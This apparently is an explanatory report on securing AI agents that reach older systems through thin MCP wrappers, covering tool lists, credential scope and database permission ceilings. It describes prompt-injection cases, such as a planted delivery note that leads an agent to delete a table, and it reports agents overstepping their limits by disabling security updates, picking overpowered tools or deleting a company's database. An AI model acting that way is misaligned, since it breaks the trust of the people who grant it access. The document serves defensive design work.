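# Security of AI agents connected to existing systems through thin wrappers

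## What a wrapper is and what older interfaces took for granted

An AI agent is a language model that chooses and carries out actions through software, often without a person checking each one. For example, an agent with access to a shop's payment system can issue a refund, whereas a chatbot can only explain the refund policy. Companies rarely rebuild their systems for agents. Instead, they keep the existing order database or customer records and put a small program called a wrapper in front. The wrapper offers the system's existing functions to the agent and passes on its calls with little added logic. Much of the security trouble with wrappers arises because the older systems behind them were built for people, or for scripts that people had written, and their designers left a good deal to those people's judgement.

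An application programming interface (API) is the means by which one program requests an action from another, such as fetching or canceling an order. The system that carries out the request is the backend. Before acting, it checks the caller's credential, a secret such as a password, key or token that proves the caller may act. A credential's scope is the set of limits written into it, such as read-only access or access to a single project. If the credential is valid and the request falls within its scope, the backend does what the request specifies.

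The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the common standard that agents use to discover and call outside tools. The AI company Anthropic introduced it in November 2024. Guidance from the US National Security Agency, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (NSA, 2026), describes it as the de facto standard in its field. When the Model Context Protocol (2026) project announced the current version in July, it counted close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main development kits. Downloads include automated rebuilds of the same software, so they are a better measure of how far MCP has spread than of how many companies run it.

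An agent runs inside a host, which may be a chat application or a programmer's editor. The host connects the agent to one or more MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools over MCP. Such a server can be a small process on the user's laptop. A tool appears to the agent as one operation with a name, a description in ordinary language and a list of inputs.

A wrapper can add very little to the API beneath it. *From REST to MCP* (Mastouri, Ksontini and colleagues, 2025) compares the repository search operation in the API of GitHub, the code-hosting service, with the matching tool in GitHub's official MCP server. The tool has almost the same inputs, with the same permitted values, and its code passes the call straight to the old API. Most of the official servers in the study work this way. Many others are generated automatically from the API's machine-readable description, according to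 Gaikwad (2026) in *Design Considerations and Profile for HTTP APIs Consumed by AI Agents*, a working draft circulated through the internet's main standards body. Gaikwad concludes that the tools lack whatever the description leaves out.

### One request, from the question to the database

Suppose Dana works on a retailer's support desk. She types into her assistant that a customer is on the phone and wants to know where order 48213 is.

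At this point the host has Dana's login, her exact words, the earlier conversation and the fact that a customer is waiting. It builds the model's input from her message, the earlier conversation and the descriptions of the available tools. Dana's name may or may not be in that input. If it is, the model receives it only as a few more words and could drop or garble it. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) warns that nobody can rely on a language model to preserve and forward a user's identity.

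The model finds a tool whose description fits the question and writes a call consisting of the tool's name and an order number. The call has no field for the customer who prompted it, so the reason for the request is lost.

Next the host sends the call to the MCP server. The specification's page on tools, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), shows a call whose main contents are a name and a set of arguments. The call also includes some technical details, such as the protocol version and, in the Model Context Protocol project's own sample, a label for the application that sent the message ("my-app", version 1.0). The label does not identify Dana, and no standard field holds her purpose.

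The Model Context Protocol deliberately withholds the whole conversation from servers. Its architecture documentation lists this as a design principle and says that the full history stays with the host. This is sensible, since a weather server doesn't need access to a support desk's correspondence. It also means that a server isn't told the purpose of a request, even when that purpose could be grounds for refusing it.

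Dana's identity can still reach the server in a token sent with the request. The Model Context Protocol requires servers that use tokens to check that each token is meant for them. But the current specification allows servers that authenticate nobody, and the NSA found that many implementations omit authentication entirely.

The server then translates the tool call into an API call and attaches a credential for the order system. In the simplest wrapper, this is the wrapper's own credential, the same one for every user. Huang and colleagues write that the backend's decision is based only on the server's identity, with no information about the agent that started the call or its intent. Their description fits the common design, but builders can improve on it by giving the wrapper a separate credential for each user. The request then shows the order system that Dana is asking, but not why, or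 that a model picked the call. An identifier such as 48213 is also no evidence that the agent presenting it may use it, so the server has to check ownership on every call. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body for open agent standards, makes this point about shopping carts.

The order system returns the record, which contains the items, the address, the tracking status and a delivery note that the customer once typed into a web form. The server passes all of it to the host, which adds it to the text that the model reads. The model tells Dana that the parcel will arrive on Thursday.

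To decide whether to allow a request, a system needs the authorization context: who asked, for whom, through what, and for what purpose. The host had nearly all of this, but in the simple design the order system received only a wrapper's name and an order number. It would have logged the same line if Dana had been looking up a neighbour out of curiosity, if a colleague had asked, or if the model had misread the number. This seldom matters much for a lookup, but a refund or a deletion would take the same route.

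### What the API could leave to people

In Dana's case, the backend behaved as it always had. Abdelwahab, writing in April 2026 for the cloud-hosting company Railway, described the old contract as "you authenticate, you call a mutation, the mutation runs", where a mutation is a request that changes something. Automated build and deployment scripts had relied on that contract for years. It worked because callers met several conditions that nobody needed to write into the API.

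Every call to an older interface could be traced to a person who knew the reason for it. A clerk opened an order because a customer had asked about it. A programmer wrote a nightly script for a purpose that a colleague could usually explain too. The API therefore didn't need to check the reason for a call. An agent starts from a loose request and works out the calls itself. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six cyber agencies from five countries, gives the example of an agent that is tasked with maximising a system's uptime and disables security updates because they force restarts. Each call that agent made could be valid.

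Scripts had the further advantage that a reviewer could read them before they ran and find any dangerous line, because a script makes the calls its author wrote. Gaikwad contrasts the human developer, who reads an API's documentation once and then writes code, with the agent, which works from the description again each time it plans a step. A reviewer can inspect the agent's instructions and tools, but the sequence of calls does not exist until the agent makes it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that the same prompt can lead to different actions, so a successful test run is weaker evidence than it would be for a script. Rewording a tool's description can also change what the agent does, without any change to the code.

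People mostly reached a backend through web pages and applications, so developers put safeguards there, such as a dialogue that asks whether the user is sure, a box in which to type the name of the thing to be deleted, or a menu that lists only the user's own customers. A caller that uses the API directly bypasses these safeguards. Railway's dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo the deletion of a storage volume, but its API deleted the volume immediately and permanently, as the company PocketOS discovered when an agent deleted its database. Abdelwahab reports that Railway has since given the API the same 48-hour window.

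Pace was a safeguard as well, though I doubt many designers would have listed it.

The slow pace of human users was also a safeguard, though few designers would have listed it as one. A person deleting records one at a time has a chance to notice a mistake after the first few. Gaikwad notes that agents send requests in bursts and retry after timeouts and unclear results. Repeating a lookup is harmless, but repeating a refund pays the customer twice unless the API detects the duplicate. A bad script could also do damage in seconds, but the programmer who wrote its loop had some chance to put a limit on it. Gaikwad offers these points as one practitioner's observations, without measurements, so they don't show how often agents repeat a harmful write in practice.

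Finally, the callers did not treat the data they read as instructions. A script that copies delivery notes into a report copies them regardless of their content, but an agent may follow instructions written in the notes.

This last difference makes prompt injection possible, in which someone puts text into material that an agent reads and the agent treats it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs, and a candidate whose CV contains hidden text telling the model to approve it. David C compares this with SQL injection, an older attack in which text from a web form runs as a database command. Programmers learned to prevent that by keeping commands and data apart. A language model has no such separation to enforce, because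 it only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. David C therefore thinks there may never be a complete fix, and advises designers to limit what a model can do if an injection succeeds. In Dana's case, the delivery note is an obvious place for such text, because a stranger wrote it.

None of these assumptions held perfectly before agents. Thieves used stolen keys, and people clicked through warnings without reading them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners accordingly want companies to handle agents within their existing security frameworks, starting with least privilege, the rule that a program should have only the authority it needs for its job. They also acknowledge that controls designed for humans do not always work for agents. Both positions seem right, and the second matters more as agents make a larger share of calls. At Honeycomb, which sells monitoring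 software, agents already make nearly 20% of all monthly interactive queries, according to a statement in the Model Context Protocol project's July announcement.

### Three causes of harm

When an agent does damage through a wrapper, the cause may be a flaw in the wrapper's code, a mistake of the agent's own, or an outsider's influence on the agent. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US government's standards institute, draws similar lines. It sets apart the weaknesses that agents share with all other software. Among the risks that come from the model, it then distinguishes attacks, including those through the data a model reads, from harmful behaviour by a model that nobody has compromised. (NIST also lists backdoors that someone has planted in the model itself, which are mainly a worry for whoever chooses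 the model.)

A code flaw is the familiar kind of problem. If the order wrapper fails to check its inputs, a malformed order number might return other customers' records. A programmer can fix the flaw and confirm the fix with a test.

An agent can make a mistake without a bug or an attacker being involved. Dana asks about a late parcel, and the agent, trying to help, cancels the order and places a new one. The wrapper and the order system both worked as their builders intended, so there is nothing in them to patch. The company can decide beforehand which operations the agent may call and make sure that someone can reverse them.

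An outsider can influence an agent through what it reads, such as a delivery note, an email or a tool description from a malicious server. The agent then uses a valid credential to do something its user never wanted. The outsider is anyone who lacks the authority for the action, and may well be an employee. In one scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an employee outside the privileged IT group asks an update agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it.

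A mistake and an outside influence look the same to the backend, because in both cases it receives a permitted request with a valid credential. An investigator can tell them apart only from a record of what the agent had read and what its user had asked for. Such records are often missing. The NSA reports that many MCP implementations keep no logs, or only minimal operational ones.

Several causes can also combine in one attack. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an agent that sorts customer-support tickets and looks up accounts. An attacker takes over a third-party scheduling component that the agent uses. Because the agent still relies on permission decisions stored at start-up, sensitive account operations go through without a fresh check. Checking permission at every call would have stopped those operations, but it would not have stopped a misleading ticket from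 leading the agent to misuse an operation it was allowed to perform.

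## Deciding which operations the agent may call

An API usually has many more operations than any one job needs. Suppose the retailer's order system has 120, from looking up an order to deleting a customer's account. One-to-one wrapping turns every operation into a tool, so Dana's agent would get 120 tools. The builder can instead include only the few operations that the support desk uses, perhaps order lookup and parcel tracking. The builder can also write new tools that each handle a whole task. A "report a late parcel" tool might look up the order, check the carrier's status and open a claim, with the order number as its only input.

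An agent cannot use a wrapper to call an operation that the wrapper doesn't offer, even if the agent has misread Dana's request or been misled by a delivery note. But the wrapper's credential may still permit that operation. Morrow (2026), in *Scaling GitHub for your Agents*, reports that many users kept access tokens in plain text where their agents could reach them. An agent that can also run commands could use such a token to call the API directly, bypassing the wrapper's tool list.

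### What official servers offer

Mastouri and colleagues studied what builders choose in practice. They began with Anthropic's official catalogue of MCP servers on 31 July 2025. Of its 345 entries, 279 led to source code, and 165 of those came from vendors with a publicly documented REST API. REST is the usual style of web API, in which each request pairs an action, such as reading or deleting, with an address. The researchers then dropped projects with fewer than ten stars (bookmarks from GitHub users), which left 116.

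Two researchers separately traced every tool through the code to the first outside system it contacted, and a third helped settle disagreements. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Two servers built their tool lists from each user's settings, so the researchers could not count their tools. Of the other 114 servers, 87 used the vendor's REST API for every tool and 14 used it for some, so 88.6% used it for at least one tool. The share is probably lower among MCP servers in general, because the researchers had excluded vendors without a public REST API.

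In 80 (92%) of the 87 servers built entirely on REST, every tool simply passed requests to the backend, as GitHub's repository search tool does, adding only routine work such as logging in and handling errors. The other seven servers did more in at least one tool, but only three added controls such as rate limits or cleaning of the returned text. Anyone connecting an official server should therefore assume that the backend's own checks are the only ones, unless the code shows otherwise.

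Sixty-four of the 87 servers (73.6%) offered all their tools, with no setting to switch any of them off. These servers had a median of 16 tools, compared with 35 for the servers that had such a setting. When the setting is missing, the list can sometimes be narrowed on the agent's side instead. Fox (2025) recommends narrowing it there in *Filter the tools from MCP servers*, because a server can expose dozens of tools when a task needs only a handful.

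Most vendors have not given agents their whole API, because "all their tools" means only the tools that the builder chose to create. For 42 servers, the vendor had published a machine-readable description of the API, so the researchers could compare the tools with the underlying API operations. They matched the tools of ten servers by hand and used the language model GPT-4.1 for the rest. On the hand-matched tools, the model picked exactly the same operations as the researchers 78% of the time, so the counts are approximate.

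The median server exposed 19% of its vendor's operations. Size made a large difference: the median was 68% for APIs with up to 25 operations and 6% for those with more than 300. Only five servers exposed everything. Deletions were less likely to become tools than reads or other changes:

| Type of operation | Number in the 42 APIs | Number exposed | Share exposed | Average share per API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
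| Read | 3,418 | about 663 | 19.4% | 38.2% |
| Create or change | 2,679 | about 293 | 10.9% | 28.1% |
| Delete | 867 | about 57 | 6.6% | 20.4% |

The number exposed follows from the published shares. For deletions, 6.57% of 867 is about 57.

The last column is much higher because it gives every API equal weight. Suppose one API has 4 delete operations and its server exposes 3 of them, or 75%. Another API has 100 and its server exposes 2, or 2%. The average of the two shares is 38.5%, yet the servers expose only 5 of the 104 delete operations, or 4.8%. The real data follow the same pattern, since servers for small APIs expose most of the available operations. The 6.6% is the better measure of the share of all delete operations that agents can reach through these servers. For a single small API, the share is likely to be larger.

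Servers exposed even smaller shares of some other groups: 5.3% of the operations that vendors had marked as outdated and, on average, 4.5% of an API's operations for managing permissions and 5.6% of those for managing logins. Mastouri and colleagues conclude that builders select operations deliberately, since random omission would have affected all types equally. Popularity may also explain part of the pattern, because people look things up more often than they delete them.

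The figure of 57 destructive operations is also a minimum, because it includes only operations that use the web's DELETE method. Operations that overwrite a record or cancel a subscription often use another method, which would put them in the table's middle row. About 350 of the 1,013 exposed operations change or delete something.

All of this describes official servers that vendors had published and other people had noticed. Community servers and wrappers that a company generates for itself may be much broader. Mastouri and colleagues built a generator that makes one tool per operation and ran it on 77 API descriptions. It produced a median of 73 tools, compared with 18 for the official servers. The samples differ, but the gap gives some idea of how much people leave out when they choose operations by hand. When the generator dropped the usual unwanted categories and merged related lookups,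 the median fell only to 49.

### Long lists and overpowered tools

GitHub's official server became the standard example of a tool list that is too long. In August 2025, Willison, in *too many model context protocol servers and LLM allocations on the dance floor*, reported a calculation by the programmer Geoffrey Huntley. The server's 93 tools took up 55,000 tokens, the small chunks of text that a model processes. A typical coding assistant had about 176,000 tokens available, so the tools used nearly a third of them before the user had asked for anything.

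GitHub largely accepted the criticism. *Adding default toolset grouping* (tonytrg, 2025) cut the default list from 102 tools and 64,600 tokens to 52 tools and 30,300 tokens by keeping the groups that people used most. Morrow, who leads the server's development, says that agents had become less effective as the list grew. By April 2026 the default was down to about 40 tools. GitHub had earlier let users choose their own tools, but most kept the default settings, so whoever sets the default decides what their agents can do. Only about 17% of users turned on the read-only mode.

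In experiments by Kate and colleagues, cited by Mastouri and colleagues, performance also fell by between 7% and 85% as the number of tools grew. That range is too wide to set a safe maximum number of tools, and newer models may perform better. A wrong choice also matters more when the list includes powerful tools. A wrong lookup wastes a few seconds, but a mistaken deletion may be permanent.

Agents also choose powerful tools that they don't need. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 simulated tasks, each with three ordinary tools and three that had more authority than the task required. Any of the six could do the job. In one task, an agent had to change an employee's manager, either through the normal personnel system, with its checks and notifications, or by writing directly to the employee database. The ordinary tools failed at first with temporary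 errors, such as a service being down for maintenance.

Six of the eleven models used an overpowered tool in more than 30% of tasks while an ordinary one was still untried. Tool failures caused much of this. GPT-5.2 started with an overpowered tool in only 5 tasks, but in 35 it turned to one after two ordinary tools had failed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used an overpowered tool. The rates show that an agent may use a powerful tool even when it has a safer one, but they don't predict how often this happens in ordinary use, because the scenarios always included a needlessly powerful alternative.

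Labeling tools with their level of authority helps somewhat. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) reran the tasks on eight models with these labels added to the tool descriptions. Early use of overpowered tools fell by up to 19.3 percentage points, but on several models the agent mostly tried each ordinary tool once and then used the overpowered one anyway. Adding an instruction to prefer the least powerful tool worked better, though the most improved model, Qwen3.5-397B, still finished only 51.1% of tasks without an overpowered tool, up from 18.8%. Neither group tested removing the overpowered tools, which would prevent the agent from choosing them.

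### Why the number of tools can mislead

A shorter list of tools doesn't always limit an agent to fewer operations. In October 2025, GitHub (2025) merged its separate tools for adding, removing and reordering sub-issues into one tool whose input selects the action, so the agent could still do all three. A reviewer who read only the new tool's name, "sub_issue_write", might not realise that it could remove sub-issues.

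The network company Cloudflare has taken this much further. Cloudflare calculates in its documentation that giving each operation in its API a separate tool would require 2,594 tools and about 1.17 million tokens, more than most models can read at once. Its server instead covers the whole API, among the largest sets of operations on any server, with two tools and about 1,000 tokens. One tool searches the API's description, and the other runs a short program that the agent has written to call the operations it found.

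### The case for offering everything

Carey writes in *Code Mode* that no collection of hand-maintained servers could keep up with Cloudflare's API of more than 2,500 operations. Cloudflare therefore limits the agent through its credential, which carries only the permissions the user chooses to grant when connecting. This is a stronger barrier than a tool list because the backend enforces it however the request arrives. However, it depends on users choosing narrow permissions. Morrow's experience with default settings gives some reason to doubt that they will, although a permission screen at least presents them with the choice.

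A list can also be too narrow to be useful. In *Why Official MCP Servers Are Thin*, Chi argues that official servers offer only the safest, mostly read-only part of their APIs because vendors cannot tell whether a request came from a person or an agent acting for that person. Chi's company sells a proxy meant to solve this problem, and Mastouri and colleagues found hundreds of write operations, which doesn't fit the claim that official servers are nearly read-only. But Chi is right that teams write their own server when they need a missing operation, and that server may get less scrutiny than the vendor's.

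Restricting which operations an agent may call also makes part of the API unavailable to it. An agent investigating an unusual fault may need an operation that no one thought to include. Poehnelt argues in *The MCP Abstraction Tax* that each layer between an agent and an API loses some fidelity, and that these losses add up for complex business systems.

These arguments are strongest where the job is open-ended and the user is an expert, such as an engineer exploring a test system. They are weaker for a support desk, where tasks repeat, outsiders write much of the text the agent reads, and staff can open the ordinary web page for the rare exception. A narrow list of allowed operations rarely gets in the way there, and it rules out many possible failures.

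### Tools shaped around tasks

Tools designed around specific tasks can recover some of the usefulness lost by limiting the agent to a short list of operations. *Designing an MCP Server for AI Agents* (Pomeroy, 2026) describes building a server for BloodHound, a security product that maps who controls what in a company's network. The team first planned to expose the existing API operations, but could not work out which one the agent was supposed to use. They cut the server down to a few tools, then added new ones for questions an analyst would ask, such as who controls a given account. They kept a tool for free-form database queries as a fallback, but made it read-only and limited its reach.

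The security benefit comes from specifying more of the work in code. With the "report a late parcel" tool, a programmer decides which three calls happen and in what order, so a reviewer can check them in advance, as with an ordinary script. The tool can also reject an order that isn't late.

Nordic APIs' *Why MCP Shouldn’t Wrap an API One-to-One* adds that old APIs tend to contain forgotten operations, which a one-to-one wrapper brings back into use. A human developer would probably never have found them, but the agent gets them in a list with descriptions.

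Custom tools take more work to build and can have their own bugs. Pomeroy's server has more code than the plain wrapper would have needed. A tool that performs a whole task also needs permission for every call it makes, and Morrow mentions operations that take five calls. Such a tool loses most of its benefit if it accepts an input as loose as "any query" or "any action".

### Tools that arrive with an update

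A wrapper may gain new tools after a company has approved the existing ones. This is especially likely with one-to-one wrappers, because their builders regenerate them when the API changes. If the backend team adds an operation for exporting all customers, the next build can turn it into a tool, even if the team didn't consider agents when adding it.

According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog, a server using the current version of the protocol specifies how long a host may reuse its copy of the tool list, and the host can request notification when the list changes. Both features keep the host's copy current, but the host determines whether a person sees a new tool or has to approve it.

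A list of tools the agent may call is safer than a list of blocked tools, because a blocklist lets in anything new. According to its documentation, GitHub lets users enable every tool, whole groups of tools or single tools by name. When GitHub (2026) added a tool in January 2026 for checking on its coding agent's jobs, users who had enabled everything, or the group containing that tool, would have received it automatically, while users who had listed single tools would not.

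Even a list of allowed tool names doesn't prevent those tools from gaining new abilities. The same GitHub update let an existing tool that assigns work to the coding agent also pass on custom instructions. On Cloudflare's server, the agent can call a new product as soon as Cloudflare adds it to the API, without any change to the tool list. Only the credential's permissions can block new operations there.

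### How to tell that a list is too broad

A reviewer can start by asking which task would fail without each tool. If nobody can name one, the agent shouldn't have that tool. Dana's desk needs to look up orders and track parcels, and perhaps to start a return. It doesn't need to delete customer accounts, and if a customer asks for that once a month, a person can do it on the web page. Usage records also help, but they aren't enough on their own, because a tool that staff use twice a year may still be essential.

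The reviewer should then check each tool's inputs as well as its name. If a tool accepts a choice of actions, a database query or a piece of code, the reviewer should count every operation the tool can perform. Twenty tools that each read one kind of record may be much safer than a single tool that runs any query.

Another warning sign is a pair of tools that do the same job when one is more powerful than the other. Experiments by Yang and colleagues suggest that an agent will sometimes use the more powerful one, especially when the weaker one has just failed. Tools for managing logins, permissions or user accounts also need a specific justification, since most official servers leave them out.

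Operations that are acceptable individually can be unsafe together. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) draws on Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text from outsiders, and a way to send information out. An agent with all three can follow an instruction planted in outside text and leak the data. The tools may come from different servers, so the reviewer has to look at everything connected to the same agent. The agent at Dana's desk already reads customer records, which are private, and delivery notes, which can contain text from outsiders. Adding a harmless-looking tool that emails any address would also let it send customer data out.

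Finally, the reviewer should find out what enforces the list. If a tool is only hidden from the model on the agent's side, the server will still run it for any other caller. When given an older type of access token, GitHub's server hides the tools that token cannot use. With newer tokens, which allow finer control over permissions, it shows every tool and leaves the API to reject calls the token doesn't permit. The length of the list is therefore not a reliable measure of the agent's authority, and even an agent with a short list may hold a credential that can delete everything.

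## Deciding what authority the wrapper's credential carries

Suppose the retailer removes "cancel order" from the tools Dana's agent can call, but keeps the wrapper's old credential, which can cancel any order. The order system never receives the tool list, so it will still accept a cancellation that arrives with that credential.

The request might come from a bug in the wrapper, an agent that has found the key in a file, or a thief who has copied the key to another machine. In the PocketOS case, the backend carried out the deletion because the agent's token allowed it. To make the backend refuse such requests from any source, the company has to narrow what the credential allows.

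Least privilege is the rule that a program should hold only the authority its job needs. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) traces it to the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder, who in 1975 applied it to users as well as programs. Its main benefit is limiting the damage from an accident or error. Under this rule, a credential should be limited in the data it can reach and how long it lasts, as well as the operations it allows, so a read-only key that can read every customer's record for years is still broad.

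### What database servers ask for

The most detailed evidence on excess authority comes from MCP servers that connect agents to SQL databases, which store data in tables and take commands in the SQL language. In *MAP*, Ma, Dai and colleagues (2026) searched 10,862 server records from two public collections and found 272 code repositories for such servers, 254 of which they could download.

For each server, they read the setup instructions and sample configuration to find which rights its author told users to grant. They then searched the code for database operations. They sorted the rights and the operations into the same ranks: read, write (adding, changing or deleting rows) and administer (creating, altering or removing whole tables, or managing roles). They counted the rights as excessive if they ranked higher than every operation in the code.

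By that test, 207 of the 254 servers (81.5%) requested too much authority. Forty-seven explicitly requested full administrative rights, and 31 of those contained only operations that read rows or add new ones. One server's instructions recommended a superuser account, which can do anything in the database, for code that only read three tables of metadata. The request was not always excessive, since the researchers got 33 of the 47 servers running and 11 of those did contain administrative operations.

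These figures describe published setup instructions, which a careful administrator can ignore to create a narrower account. The comparison may also understate what a server needs because it leaves out queries that exist only once the server is running, so some of the 207 servers may use the extra rights. But the ranks are too coarse to identify a server that needs one table when its instructions call for read access to all of them. The 81.5% is therefore good evidence that setup instructions are a poor guide to the rights a server needs, but it doesn't show how many live systems have granted too much.

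Ma and colleagues also found hardcoded credentials, which are secrets written directly into a program's files, in 46 repositories (18.1%). This count excludes placeholders and examples that could not work. The files contained 252 passwords and 83 complete connection strings, which combine a database's address with the login details. The owner has to change such a password, not just delete it from the current version, because the repository's history keeps earlier versions.

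### One reporting server, two accounts

Suppose the retailer's managers want sales figures, so an engineer connects an agent to the order database through a reporting server. The server only needs to read the orders table, but the engineer uses an administrator's connection string, which is already at hand and works the first time.

For weeks the reports are correct. Then the agent reads a delivery note that contains a planted instruction, or misunderstands a request to leave out old test orders, and the server sends a command that removes the orders table. The database runs the command because the administrator's account has permission to remove tables.

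Ma and colleagues staged a similar failure. They gave an administrator's credential to a server meant only for analysis, and its normal reporting query worked. Hostile text in the agent's context then led the server to delete a table of users' names and email addresses. The database's log showed an administrative operation by an authorized account, but did not show that the server was meant only to read data.

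Now suppose the engineer had created an account that can only read the orders table. The agent makes the same mistake and the server sends the same command, but the database returns an error. The table stays intact even though nobody spotted the planted text and the model is no better at resisting it.

Ma and colleagues turn this idea into a general rule. Their ranking puts read at the bottom, write in the middle and administer at the top. Whoever deploys a server gives its process, the running copy of the program, a ceiling equal to the highest rank its job requires. An operation may go ahead only if:

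rank of the operation ≤ ceiling of the process

A server can perform operations at or below its ceiling, so one with a write ceiling can read and write but can't remove a table. The reporting server would have a read ceiling, which blocks writing and administering.

The ranking is simple enough to apply to any database, but it is coarse. Deleting rows counts as writing, so a server that only adds rows must have a ceiling that also lets it delete existing ones. The read rank doesn't distinguish between tables either, whereas a database account can. The difference matters if the database also has a table of customers' email addresses:

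| Command from the reporting server | Rank | Administrator's account | Account that can only read orders | Administrator's account with a read ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read last week's orders | Read | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Read customers' email addresses | Read | Allowed | Refused | Allowed |
| Change an order | Write | Allowed | Refused | Refused |
| Remove the orders table | Administer | Allowed | Refused | Refused |

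A read ceiling would protect the retailer's data from damage, but only the narrow account would also keep the email addresses private.

### A separate account for each server

Ma and colleagues built an alternative to giving each server its own account with minimal rights, but they still call that approach a strong baseline. The database enforces the account's limits on every connection, including one made by a thief with a copied password. The log also shows which server sent each command, but not which person the server was acting for.

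Separate accounts are easier to shut down, too. If five servers share a key and one leaks it, the company must either cut off all five or leave the leaked key working while it issues new ones. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) warns that secrets shared between agents make revocation slow and incomplete. It advises giving each agent its own identity, with a named owner and a written purpose, and practising disabling it. Where a job includes both investigating and fixing, it suggests different roles or tools for reading and writing. The retailer could give order lookup a read-only account and returns a second one.

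Giving each server its own account mostly adds administrative work. Someone has to work out which rights the server needs, create the account, store and replace its secret, and close it when the server is retired. The people who run the server and those who run the database have to agree on these details, and revisit them whenever the server's job changes. Some platforms automate part of this work. Microsoft says its Azure AI Foundry, a service for building agents, automatically creates an identity for each agent and issues a limited access token when the agent calls a tool. An administrator still has to choose the roles.

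### Narrow tokens that expire

A fixed account suits the reporting server because the server's job stays the same, but a general-purpose agent may need different rights for each task. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub. An older, broad type of token gives the assistant around 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, and all of them work on every repository the user can access. Summarizing the open issues in one repository takes only two read-only tools. A newer type of token can restrict the agent to reading that repository, but if the user then asks it to fix a failing build, the token won't be enough, because the fix requires writing code. The next task may need a different repository.

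One solution is to issue a short-lived token for each task. A GitHub App, for example, can obtain tokens that last one hour and cover only specified repositories and permissions. If one leaks, it stops working within the hour, whereas a static key works until someone replaces it.

An agent can still misuse a credential before it expires, and it can disclose data in seconds. Early revocation isn't instant either. Parkinson and colleagues point out that systems may hold cached copies of a token and that requests already under way will still complete. Where misuse would be irreversible, they recommend withholding the authority entirely or requiring approval for each use.

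Somebody also has to decide what each task needs. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* argues that software can now do this. Companies settled for role-based permissions because nobody could reissue an employee's permissions for every task, but an agent's task arrives as text that a program can analyze before issuing a credential. The agent can't misuse a credential that was never issued, however capable it is. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* likewise recommends tying permissions to the current task rather than to a lasting identity. This is compatible with Microsoft's advice, since an agent can keep one identity for years while its extra permissions last minutes.

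The weak point is the analysis of the task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that a task can be ambiguous and that a manipulated prompt may request more than the user intended. If an outsider's text can influence the program that chooses the permissions, the outsider may be able to widen them. The paper also calls for tests of how often such systems refuse legitimate requests and how much burden and delay they add for users. If a system often refuses legitimate work, its users will tend to go back to using a broad key.

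Parkinson and colleagues propose giving the agent a limited budget for borrowing permissions, with higher prices for more powerful ones. The agent could compare prices before choosing an action and save budget by returning permissions early. In their example, an agent reads the code to diagnose a failing build, requests write access only when it is ready to make the fix, and returns it six minutes later. If it had requested everything at the start, it would have held write access for 20 minutes. These numbers come from a simulation with illustrative settings, and the authors leave open whether real agents would respond to the prices.

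The Model Context Protocol already has a simpler way to add permissions as needed. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), a server that receives a token with too little scope should refuse the request and name the missing scope. The host can then request a new token, and should ask for the old scopes along with the new one so that earlier operations keep working. Permissions therefore tend to accumulate as the agent moves between tasks, unless something else removes them.

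Hosts can also request too much at the start. Under the specification, if the server doesn't name a scope in its first refusal, the host should request every scope on the server's published list. That list is supposed to be minimal, but Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes publishing all possible scopes as a common mistake. If a server does this, a host that follows the specification will request all of them.

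All of these rules apply to the token that the host sends to the MCP server. The specification forbids the server from passing this token on, so the wrapper needs another credential for the backend, and the rules don't limit what that credential can do. A company could issue its agents narrow tokens that expire after an hour while the wrapper holds an administrator key that never expires. Only the wrapper's code would then stop an agent with a read-only token from deleting data. Anyone reviewing a connection should ask for the scope of both credentials.

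### A check outside the server

If a company can't easily narrow an account's permissions, perhaps because several servers share the account, it can still enforce a limit between the agent and the database. Ma and colleagues compared places to do this. A check on MCP messages would cover the tool call, but not necessarily the SQL command the server then sends. Code inside the server can inspect the command, but a compromised server could skip the check. A proxy in front of the database can read and block commands, but it can't reliably tell which server sent a command if several share an account. The operating system's usual access controls can identify the sender, but they don't normally distinguish reading a table from deleting it.

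Their own system, MAP, runs inside the operating system and checks both the sender's identity and the content of the command. When a server on MAP's list is about to send a database message, MAP finds the keyword that opens the SQL command and looks up its rank. If the rank is above the server's ceiling, MAP blocks the command before it reaches the database. MAP treats any keyword it doesn't recognize as administering. A command that passes must still satisfy the database's own permissions. Neither the server nor the database needs any changes.

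MAP made the right decision for every combination of the three ceilings and eight common SQL operations. The legitimate operations the researchers tried also continued to run on the 123 of the 254 servers they got working. In another test, on 31 working servers with hardcoded credentials, every attempt to write or administer under a read ceiling failed, including those made with a valid administrator's password.

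The check added 28 microseconds, or 4.4%, to the mean query time, which nobody waiting for a language model's answer would notice. The slowest queries were delayed more, with the 99th percentile rising by 725 microseconds, or 39.6%. Median throughput fell by 13.6%, from 1,418 to 1,225 queries per second. That drop could matter for a heavily used database, but would hardly matter for a reporting server that handles a few questions an hour. Someone also has to assign each server's ceiling and keep it up to date.

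The prototype works only with MySQL and PostgreSQL, and Ma and colleagues tested it with the server and database on the same machine. Message types that it doesn't support pass through to the database unchecked. It also can't stop someone who copies the password and connects from a machine without MAP. Because of these gaps, it works better as a second barrier than as a replacement for an account with narrow permissions, and Ma and colleagues present it as an additional layer of defense.

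### Why teams still use broad keys

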